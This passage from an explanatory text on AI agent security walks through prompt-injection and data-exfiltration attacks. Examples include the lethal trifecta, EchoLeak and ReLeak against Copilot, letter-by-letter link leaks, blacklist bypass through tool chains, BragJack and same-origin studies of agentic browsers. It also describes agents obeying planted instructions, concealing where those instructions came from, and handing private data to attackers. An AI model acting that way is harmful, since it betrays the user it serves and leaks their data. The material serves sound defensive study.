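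Giving access tokens a short lifetime does little good if the refresh token is stored in the same database, because a thief who copies both can often keep renewing the access. A service like Context.ai's has to keep the refresh token where the agent and its host can't read it, such as in a separate credential broker that issues an access token for each task.

Ruth probably couldn't get the narrow token from her provider today because mail scopes are too coarse. To enforce the limit, her employer would have to put its own program between the agent and the mailbox. It can take simpler steps now, such as refusing "Allow All" requests from applications it hasn't approved. Ruth could also connect the agent to a separate mailbox that receives only travel confirmations. A full-access token for that mailbox would expose about as many messages as the folder. However, a thief could still send mail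 from the mailbox and keep reading it until someone revoked the token.

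## How can tools that are safe alone leak data together?

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but an attacker who can get hostile text in front of an agent may not need to steal one. The text can lead the agent to read private data with one tool and send it out with another, even though each tool works as its author intended.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

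- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out, such as opening a web address

Suppose Ruth's agent can read her mail, read her calendar and fetch web pages. An attack could go like this:

1. A stranger emails Ruth about her Lisbon hotel. The message says that guests must confirm their schedule by opening a web address with next week's appointments added to the end.
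2. Ruth asks her agent whether there is any news from the hotel. The agent searches her mail, and the host puts the stranger's message in the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls the calendar tool. It returns her meetings, including one with a company that her employer is secretly planning to buy.
4. The model asks the web tool to open the address. The stranger's server records every address that visitors request, so the stranger now has her appointments.

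Nobody stole a credential here, and a token that only permitted reading the calendar would not have helped.

Cutting off access to all private data would stop the theft, but disconnecting the calendar would still leave Ruth's other emails, which the stranger could ask for instead. Her mailbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so a mail tool that can also send messages supplies all three parts of the trifecta by itself. Willison gives the real example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories and publish data from them in a pull request.

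Without untrusted content, the stranger would have no way to give the agent instructions. Ruth's data could still leak through an agent's mistake or a malicious server like the fake Postmark one, so the trifecta is necessary for theft by prompt injection but not for every leak. Untrusted content is hard to avoid, because an agent that ignored everything strangers write couldn't read a hotel's reply. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* describes a demonstration from September 2025 in which the hostile text arrived in a calendar invitation.

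If the agent had no way to send data out, the stranger could influence it but would receive nothing. The agent might still delete a meeting or give Ruth a wrong answer. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, widely available since June 2026, that limits outgoing requests. OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of answers. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of cases, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest part to remove without making an agent much less useful.

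Completely removing any one part therefore prevents this kind of theft. Even when all three are present, an attack succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, but that is no longer true of every product. In July 2026, a testing company hired by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against Claude Code running three recent models in its automatic approval mode, and none succeeded. However, the test used only 72 prepared scenarios, and Willison wants more independent confirmation.

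### Why checking each tool misses the problem

Zha and colleagues, who scanned the code of 10,121 MCP servers, give an example of two tools on one server. `execute_command` runs commands but blocks any that contain a blacklisted word, such as the command for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to disk. A reviewer would see that `write_file` only creates files and that `execute_command` blocks the dangerous commands on its list.

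An attacker can get around the blacklist by saving a forbidden command in a script with `write_file` and then running the script with `execute_command`. The blacklist checks the text of the request, which now contains only the script's name.

```
SOURCE               EDGE                        SINK
attacker's text
      |
      v
 write_file --- script saved on disk ---> execute_command

|

v

forbidden command runs
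```

A source is a place where data enters, such as untrusted input or a private file. A sink is an operation that can do damage, such as running a command or sending a network request. The edge is the saved script, which carries data from one tool to the other. Neither tool's code calls the other, so conventional code analysis finds no connection between them.

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such connections. It works in four steps:

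1. It finds the code behind each tool, and a language model labels the sources and sinks in it.
2. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether one could pass data to the other or set up something the other needs. Each yes becomes an edge.
3. Fixed rules keep only chains that begin with untrusted input, end in a dangerous sink, pass data along at least one edge and contain at most four tools.
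4. The model drafts a test for each remaining chain, with an effect that a person could observe, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts the result as a report.

It also looks for flaws within single tools, and 31% of its reports concerned chains. The researchers tested every report from a random sample of 100 servers, chosen to reflect the mix of marketplaces and programming languages:

| Type of report | All servers | Tested | Confirmed |
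|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| Tool chain | 8,422 | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 (83%) |

To test whether the last tool in each chain was faulty by itself, the researchers ran it alone, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, and also tried repeated and encoded inputs. They reproduced the harmful effect in none of the 19 cases. Some input they didn't try might have worked, but the result is good evidence that the harm came from the combination. Three existing scanners that examine each tool separately reported no chains on these servers.

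The total of 8,422 doesn't show how common real chains are, because nobody has tried to reproduce most of the reported chains and a sample of 20 is small. If the 20 reports were independent, 19 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, so the reports weren't fully independent.

The sample also contained no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports. Large servers have many more possible connections, since 10 tools form 90 ordered pairs and 50 tools form 2,450. Several reports may also describe the same fault reached by different paths. Grouping reports that shared a final tool and a type of flaw reduced the 8,422 chain reports to 6,848 groups.

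SCAN-MCP misses real chains too. With its filters off, it found eight more in the sample that the researchers could confirm, along with many more false alarms. It also examines each server separately, so it doesn't check pairs of tools on different servers. If Ruth's agent uses three servers with ten tools each, that excludes 600 of its 870 ordered pairs of tools, and the attack through her mail, calendar and web tools could depend on them.

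Nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is a better indication of how common chains are. The researchers collected the servers in mid-2025, so the share may be different now. Because they called the tools themselves, their tests show that the chains work but not how often a model would follow a stranger's instructions to use them.

One confirmed chain involved a server that lets an agent control a browser. In the test, the agent opened an attacker's page, clicked its file-selection button and uploaded a file from the user's computer to the attacker's server. Opening a page and clicking a button seem to affect only the browser, and uploading files is normal on the web. Together, these actions supplied the untrusted content, the private data and the means of sending that data out. The vendor first called this report out of scope, then changed how the upload tool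 handles file paths about two weeks later.

Tools can also add private data to the prompt without the user asking for it. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted recognisable text in files, environment variables and tool arguments, then called tools from 33 repositories. Tools from 12 of the repositories returned planted text in output that a model would read. Some may only have repeated an argument, which is usually harmless, so fewer than 12 may have exposed a file or an environment variable. Once a secret is in the prompt, any tool that can send data outside the system can leak it.

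### EchoLeak and its successors

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could make Copilot leak this data after a stranger sent a single email. It was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked:

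1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as taking leave, and repeats the instructions in each one. This makes Copilot's search likely to retrieve the email for many different questions.
2. An employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the search brings part of the email into the prompt. Microsoft's injection filter misses it because the instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention AI.
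3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image. Microsoft normally removed outside links and images from answers, but its software overlooked a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of these belonged to Teams, its chat service, and could fetch outside addresses on request. Teams therefore contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

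The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't show the employee where the instructions came from. Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages, because the data could leave when the browser automatically loaded images. Someone who reviewed only Copilot's tools would have missed this route.

Aim told Microsoft about the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no customers were affected. Ravia thinks no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so customers had to rely on Microsoft's fix.

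On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a follow-up to EchoLeak. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

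The image route sent the data through Bing, Microsoft's search engine (NEXO CAUSAL, *ReLeak*, 2026). Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft seems to have closed the route through Teams without making sure that no other approved domain could forward data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from that conclusion, but three new attacks on the same product are good evidence for it.

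### Carrying data from one connector to another

A May 2026 report in Willison's collection describes an attack on another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, that could move data from file storage into email and from there to an attacker. The agent could email its own user without asking for approval, which looks safe because the only recipient is already allowed to see the data.

But the emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email made the user's mail program request them. The agent could also reach OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, which can create download links that work without a login. Hostile instructions could make the agent put such a link into an image address and include the image in an email to the user. When the user opened the email, the attacker would receive the link and could download the whole file. Limiting the amount of outgoing data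 would have done little to prevent this, because only a short address had to leak.

Asking for approval before every email would have given the user a chance to stop the attack, though they might well have approved a message to their own inbox. Blocking outside images in the agent's emails would have been more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

Researchers at Check Point, a security company, demonstrated a similar theft from ChatGPT in September 2026. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* describes how ChatGPT answered the victim's visible question while also following a hidden command to read the victim's Gmail through a connector and pass what it found to the attacker. The attack required the hidden command to be in the victim's session and used an internal OpenAI service as the channel. OpenAI has shut that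 service down, according to ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026).

Each new connector can add both private data and hostile text. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, an account of earlier attacks on ChatGPT, describes this risk for services including Outlook, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. In one demonstration, the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to every address stolen from the victim's inbox, so the attack could spread. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, the same month it made connectors generally available.

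### Hidden ways out

Vendors usually respond to these attacks by blocking the channel that the data left through. Finding every such channel is difficult, because data can leave through anything the agent does that an attacker can observe.

Anthropic tried to prevent leaks through Claude's web tool by not letting the model write its own addresses. Claude could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited those links by building a website with a separate link for each letter and telling Claude that it had to spell out the user's name to log in. Claude followed the links one letter at a time, and the order of its requests revealed the name to the website. The attack also extracted the user's home city and employer.

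Each choice among 26 links reveals one letter, so leaking a ten-letter surname takes ten requests. This is slow but works for a password or a short key. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

A list of approved domains may not prevent a leak if an attacker can also use a domain on the list. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that hostile instructions could make the agent upload files to that API with the attacker's API key, which put the files in the attacker's account. To prevent this, the host would also have had to check whose account was receiving the data.

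Superhuman, an email application, made a similar mistake by allowing images from Google's document service. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, explains that Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data that arrives in a web address. An image address could therefore submit the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form. Willison (2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any link in a chat to show a preview, so an agent can leak data by posting a link, even if nobody clicks it. Developers can turn off previews for messages their application posts to Slack.

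Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports a way for data to leave the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The table compares it with three cases from Willison's collection.

| Product | Way out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo, a coding assistant | Image address containing private code | Limited links and images to trusted domains |
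| Salesforce Agentforce | Image from an approved domain that had expired, so researchers could register it | Corrected the list and blocked links to untrusted addresses |
| Supabase's MCP server for databases | Reply in a support ticket that the attacker could read | Documentation recommends read-only access |
| ChatGPT's code environment | Hidden connection to the internet | Fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026 |

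The Supabase case shows how an ordinary tool argument can leak data. The agent was supposed to write to the database, and the attacker only had to choose what it wrote and where. Ruth's calendar tool could also leak data, even with the web tool removed. If it can invite guests, an attacker could send an email telling the agent to create an event, invite an outside address and put the contents of her mail in the description.

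According to PromptArmor, administrators can make an application read-only in ChatGPT, and can block a tool or require approval for it in Claude. Read-only access would stop Ruth's agent from inviting a stranger to an event, but it wouldn't stop a leak through a web tool, because even a request to read a page sends a web address to the server.

Restricting one tool can still leave another route for data to leak. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Atlassian's workplace agent that got around a company-wide restriction on web search and exposed work tickets and internal documents in the attacker's logs. Administrators therefore have to consider what all the connected tools can do together, including what the browser or mail program does with their output. Information-flow control automates part of this by tracking where data came from and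 limiting where it may go.

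## Why does browser automation break, and when is that a security problem?

The travel website Ruth uses has no API for customers, so her agent books hotels through a browser. Web pages change without notice, so an agent that found the right button on Monday may miss it on Tuesday. Most of these failures only waste time. They become a security problem when an outsider can influence what a misdirected click does, or can reach the browser's saved logins and the software that controls it.

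### How an agent clicks a button

A browser agent needs a controller, a program that carries out the model's requests in the browser. One common choice is Playwright, an open-source controller from Microsoft that has its own MCP server. The model can receive a page as HTML, an accessibility snapshot or a screenshot. HTML, the page's code, is complete but long. An accessibility snapshot is a shorter outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and text, based on the information browsers provide to screen readers for blind users. With a screenshot, the model has to work out the coordinates to click.

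Playwright's *Snapshots* describes how each element in a snapshot gets a reference, such as e12. Part of a hotel page could look like this:

```
- heading "Double room, €140" [ref=e8]
- button "Reserve" [ref=e12]
- link "Cancellation terms" [ref=e15]
```

A click then takes four steps:

1. The controller takes the snapshot, and the host puts it in the prompt.
2. The model requests the tool `browser_click` with the target e12.
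3. The controller finds the element it labelled e12 and clicks it on the live page.
4. The controller returns a new snapshot, from which the model can tell whether the payment form has opened.

A reference is valid only until the page changes. If the model uses an old one, Playwright returns an error message with a suggestion to take a new snapshot. A click at old coordinates produces no such error, because it lands on whatever is at that spot. Agents still need screenshots for charts and other content that a text outline leaves out.

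### What an API provides and a browser session doesn't

An API comes with a description of what each request does. It often has version numbers, so the provider can change it without breaking older programs. Its tokens can have narrow scopes.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that the same click tool may follow a link or delete an account. The host can't predict which, because the result depends on the page's scripts and the website's servers. A shop's own text, a stranger's review and a private message can also appear on one page, and only the website's operator knows which is which.

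A logged-in session usually lets an agent do anything the user can do. Ruth's agent needs to book one room, but her session also lets it cancel other trips, change her address and pay with her saved card. Websites generally don't offer sessions with narrower permissions, such as only booking hotels under €200.

People use browser agents anyway because many services have no public API, or have one that lacks some of the website's functions. A browser also works with any site where the user has an account, without a developer writing a connector first.

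### Ordinary failures

Browser agents commonly fail in these ways:

- A developer renames a button or moves it into a menu. This breaks scripts that find the button by its name in the page's code, as Mintlify's *Accessibility Snapshots* explains, while a model that reads the visible label often copes.
- A cookie banner or subscription offer covers the button.
- The page refreshes, and the agent's references become stale.
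- The website asks for a new login, a one-time code or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs). If the agent takes too long, the code expires, and repeated attempts may lock the account.
- The page hangs after the agent clicks "Pay". The agent sees no confirmation and clicks again, and Ruth gets two rooms. Many payment APIs prevent this by letting the caller label a request, so that a repeat counts only once.

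When browser automation breaks, an error message is the safest result because it prompts the agent to check the page again. It is worse if the agent clicks the wrong thing and continues as if the click had worked. An attacker can also exploit the way an agent usually gets past obstacles, because an agent that fills in every identity check to finish its task will also fill in a fake one.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with fake identity checks, prize offers and urgent notices on pages for tasks such as shopping and travel planning. In one example, an agent completing a survey submitted the user's personal details to a pop-up that demanded identity verification. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average across five agent frameworks. All the main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents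 would be deceived. The attacker needed their own website, or a hijacked advertisement or widget on someone else's, and didn't have to hide any commands for the model.

### The gap between looking and acting

A model takes several seconds to decide on a click, and the page can change in the meantime. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. A person would notice and wait, but an agent that had already chosen its coordinates could click the advertisement.

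They define the flaw precisely. Let s₁ be the page when the agent checks it and s₂ the page when it acts, and let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to on page s. The agent is vulnerable when

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

Changes elsewhere on the page therefore do no harm, provided that the click still means the same thing.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, including eBay and Amazon. They used three kinds of change:

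- The layout changed. For example, a subscription box appeared where the "Enter" button had been.
- The data changed. An agent with instructions to buy a ticket for at most $600 saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before it clicked.
- Something expired, such as a one-time login code.

Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three resisted every layout change because they selected an element instead of a position on the screen. They clicked the element if it was still there, and the action typically failed if it was gone. These three agents still failed the other nine cases, because an agent can click the correct "Buy" button after the price next to it has changed.

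Some of these cases are much less serious than others. In two of them, the agent only had to report a live share or Bitcoin price, and it failed if the price changed before it answered. A person could easily fail that test too. The ticket page didn't show the new price after the click, so the agent had no second chance to notice it.

The attacker needs only a page that the agent visits and doesn't have to break into anything or plant instructions. But a page's owner can already make its buttons do whatever they like on that page. The delay mostly helps them avoid suspicion, because late pop-ups and price changes look normal.

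To reduce the risk, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model was thinking. Their software checked this record immediately before each action, and if anything relevant had changed, it cancelled the action and alerted the user. They added this defence to one of the agents that had failed every case, and no attack worked in ten runs of each case. Adding a warning about page updates to the model's instructions had made no measurable difference.

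The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but it leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds. An attacker who schedules one change in advance then hits the gap with a probability of at most

0.13 / (15 − 10) = 0.026,

or 2.6%. In practice the researchers succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one, probably because real thinking times vary more than the formula assumes. At that rate, a page that 100,000 protected agents visited would still catch 200 to 300 of them.

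False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Advertisements and live prices change constantly, and an agent that stops at every change might never finish a task on some pages. The check also doesn't help an agent submit a login code before it expires. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as "only if the price is still $500", so that the browser blocks the click if the condition no longer holds. This would close the gap completely for the conditions the agent chose.

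Agents that operate a whole desktop have the same problem. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. In one attack, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button a second after the screenshot. Claude clicked the window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% of them and Qwen3.6-plus in none. Qwen missed the window only because it clicked slightly too low, and an attacker who knew this could move the window.

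In a second attack, an invisible layer over the web page redirected 91% to 100% of clicks, depending on the model. Comparing screenshots just before the click caught every attack that used a visible window but almost none that used the invisible layer. Monitoring the page's structure could catch some invisible changes to the page, but not a window from another program, so a desktop agent would need both checks.

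The attack Xu describes requires the attacker to already be running code in the user's desktop session, for instance through a malicious application or a hijacked library. An attacker with that access can often steal files and logins directly, so redirecting clicks adds less danger here than it does when a browser agent visits an untrusted page.

### Saved logins and open ports

After Ruth logs in, the website gives her browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with each later request to show that she has logged in. Developers often save these cookies in a file so that an agent doesn't have to log in every time. Browser Use, an open-source library for building browser agents, had a setting for such a file, according to the code in *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws.

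A copied session cookie, like a stolen OAuth token, can work without Ruth's password or phone, but it is usually worse because no scope limits what the thief can do with it. The thief needs access to the file, a backup of it or the browser. One way to get access to the browser is through an extension, an add-on that the user installs. LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* describes extensions that one attacker marketed as improvements to ChatGPT and built to steal users' accounts. According to CyberHoot's *Sneaky Browser Extensions Are Hijacking ChatGPT Sessions* (2026), extensions of this kind captured session tokens when the user opened ChatGPT, so there was no fake login page or second-factor prompt to alert the victim.

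A controller often sends its commands through the browser's debugging interface. If the browser offers this interface on a network port, any program that can connect to the port may be able to read open pages, copy cookies and click buttons. Normally, only programs on the same computer can connect, unless somebody has exposed the port to a wider network.

A website can sometimes reach control software on the user's computer too, because the request comes from the user's own browser. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* describes such a flaw in the OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw's browser control service didn't check which website a request came from, so a malicious page could open tabs or change the agent's cookies. Version 2026.2.14 rejects such requests.

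Playwright's MCP server had a similar flaw before version 0.0.40, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026). The attack used DNS rebinding, which works as follows:

1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain while the MCP server is running on their computer.
2. The attacker changes the domain's network address to that of the victim's own computer.
3. The page sends another request to the same domain. The browser considers this the same website, so the same-origin policy allows it, but the request now reaches the MCP server.
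4. The server fails to check where the request came from and runs the tool that the page asked for.

In both cases the attacker only had to get the victim to visit a page while the software was running, and no model had to follow a hostile instruction.

### Flaws in automation libraries

Browser Use lets developers list the domains that an agent may visit. In 2025, researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found a way around the list, catalogued as CVE-2025-47241. A web address can include a username and password, separated by a colon, before the domain name. Browser Use checked only the text before that colon, so an attacker could put an approved domain where the username goes and send the agent to a different site or a private service on the computer running the agent. The attacker had to get the agent to open the address, for example with hostile text on a page. Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw.

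OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 4.0 in *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). The severity depends on how a developer used the library. The list of allowed sites was empty by default, which allowed every site, so many installations had no restriction to bypass. The flaw mattered much more to a developer who relied on the list to keep an agent away from a company's internal network.

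Microsoft is more cautious about the comparable list in Playwright's MCP server. It says in the instructions, reproduced in GitLink's *Playwright MCP*, that the list "does not serve as a security boundary".

More recent flaws involve files. In August, CraftedSignal's *Arbitrary File Write in browse-mcp Leading to Host Code Execution* (2026) reported that browse-mcp, another browser MCP server, didn't check where its download and saved-session tools wrote files. An attacker who could choose the file path could overwrite a system settings file and run code on the computer. The file upload that SCAN-MCP found instead moved data from the computer to a website. Browser Use's separate web interface also had a file-path flaw, published on 30 August. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82637* (2026) rated it medium severity and listed no evidence of attacks as of 28 November.

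### BragJack

Some browsers now have a built-in agent, and users can add one to other browsers as an extension. In September 2026, Forever Security showed that a malicious extension could take control of the AI features in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains the attack, called BragJack.

Each product has a component inside the browser that can take actions, such as clicking or opening files. The component receives its orders from the vendor's servers through one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Perplexity's Comet browser. The attack had three steps:

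1. The user installs an extension with permission to change web pages and the browser's network traffic. Both permissions are common.
2. The extension inserts its own code into the trusted page.
3. The code sends orders to the component, which accepts them because they come from the right page.

This is another confused deputy problem. Extensions can already read and change web pages and access cookies, as Unit 42 points out, but they normally can't read arbitrary files on the computer or turn on the camera without asking. In some products, the AI component had those abilities, and the extension gained them by controlling it.

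| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Use camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. The public catalogue of flaws lists both, with a severity of 8.8 for Chrome's and 4.2 for Edge's. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account, though it says that all five vendors paid it rewards, from $600 to $7,000. These were demonstrations, not real attacks, and they required the malicious extension to be running already. That condition is realistic, since the attacker behind the fake ChatGPT add-ons also depended on people installing extensions.

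In May 2026, CyberScoop reported that LayerX had found a bug in Claude's Chrome extension that let any other extension, even one without special permissions, plant hidden instructions.

A browser extension may also be able to attack programs outside the browser. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a November demonstration in which an extension could use Claude Dispatch, an Anthropic feature, to approve prompts and run code through Claude's desktop application. Asking the user to approve each risky action gives little protection against this attack, because the extension can approve the action itself.

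## Can a web page turn a browser agent against its user?

A web page can turn an agent against its user if the agent follows instructions in the page's text or is tricked by the page. The page then gains some of the agent's access to the user's other websites, even though browsers have kept websites separate from each other for three decades. Newer models resist most planted instructions, but an attacker can keep rewriting those instructions. The strictest defence also interrupts the user more often.

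### One agent, two tabs

Suppose Ruth has her webmail open in one tab and a travel forum in another. Both pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops the forum's scripts from reading her mail.

A page's origin is the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address. A script can normally read data from another page only if all three match. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a website therefore have different origins.

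The policy restricts scripts and leaves people free to do what they like. Ruth can copy a sentence from an email and paste it into the forum. An agent can do the same without her noticing:

1. Ruth asks her agent to find her hotel booking in her mail. The agent reads the page, and the host adds the text to the prompt.
2. She then asks it to post a question about the hotel on the forum. A stranger's post there says that new members must include their latest booking confirmation.
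3. The model finds the confirmation earlier in the prompt and types it into the reply box.
4. The browser sends the post as if Ruth had written it.

The browser had nothing to block, because no script on the forum read her mail.

An attack can happen within a single tab. Many pages display content from another website, such as an advertisement, in an embedded frame called an iframe. The same-origin policy separates the frame from the page around it, but an agent that looks at the whole page may read both.

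### The Washington study

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven products handle this boundary for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They put test pages on two domains, asked each agent about text in frames, other tabs and form fields, and asked it to type into a page.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when asked |
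|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
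| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four products could both read a frame from another site and type into the page: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. An attacker could exploit this by building a page with such a frame and a form that submits itself. A hidden instruction on the page would direct the agent, when the user asks for a summary, to include the frame's contents and type the summary into the form.

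Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft only on Atlas, where a page could steal from a frame embedded in it and a frame could steal from the page around it. The second attack is more realistic, because websites with private data usually prevent other sites from embedding them or don't show the user as logged in when embedded. A malicious advertisement on a webmail page, however, would be beside the user's mail.

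The other three products met the conditions for the attack, but their models refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injection. The researchers didn't try to write a better one. In these products, the separation between websites depends on the model's ability to resist hostile text.

Some products also had abilities that would make a successful injection worse. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own scripts in any page or frame, because it is an extension with access to every site. Edge read other tabs freely, but it couldn't type what it found into a page.

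Chat memory can carry information between sites without any prompt injection. Comet correctly listed animals that a fictional Alice liked by drawing on several pages from earlier conversations. If Ruth's agent once summarised a fake bank website, it could later give her that site's phone number as her bank's, even if it recognised the fraud at the time.

Brave, Google and Microsoft gave the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, OpenAI because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox's developers didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. OpenAI's objection to the evidence is reasonable, since in the study's basic test of obedience the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions. But the missing boundary is a weakness even if no one has yet built the best attack on it.

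Microsoft partly funded the study, and its Edge browser was among the more restrictive products. The researchers published their test pages, so others can check the result. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, also supports the main finding. The company built its own data-theft attacks against browsers it didn't name and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents.

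Some vendors already limit which sites an agent can use. Google restricts Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites qualify. Anthropic blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. The two researchers still recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

### How often data crosses over

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such leaks happen. Their study is separate from the similarly titled Washington one, which they cite, and adds a benchmark and a defence.

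The benchmark, SOPBench, mostly uses imitation websites. The user first gives the agent a task that involves private data, such as checking an insurance claim. The user then sends the agent to a different site, such as Reddit, to write a comment. The attacker has planted text there asking for the private data. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

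The tests covered five browsers and six models. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked data in 99 of 150 attacks (66%). Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked data in 92 of 150. Each pair of websites had only three runs, so the results are weak evidence about any particular pair, but the totals are far too high to be due to chance.

Attack success depended heavily on the kind of page. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked information in about 20% of attacks that used imitation Reddit pages and 98% of those that used imitation Google Forms. A request for a policy number looks normal on a form because forms are supposed to ask for information. When another model rewrote the planted text after each failed attack, the Reddit rate rose to about 54%.

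BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. In one test, a page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The agent included the frame's private data every time. The 100% rate overstates the danger, because the agent followed the request literally and few sites with private data let other sites embed them. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained hostile text, it leaked nothing.

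### Persuasion instead of commands

A hostile page can also make a harmful step look like part of the task. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this with a puzzle it called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality:

1. The user asks the agent to play a game on the attacker's page.
2. The game asks for 2 + 2 and rejects 4. The agent learns that it has to answer 5.
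3. The game tells the agent to open another page and copy the text it finds there. The link leads to the user's work account on GitHub, where the text is a login credential for a server.
4. The agent enters the credential in the game and wins.

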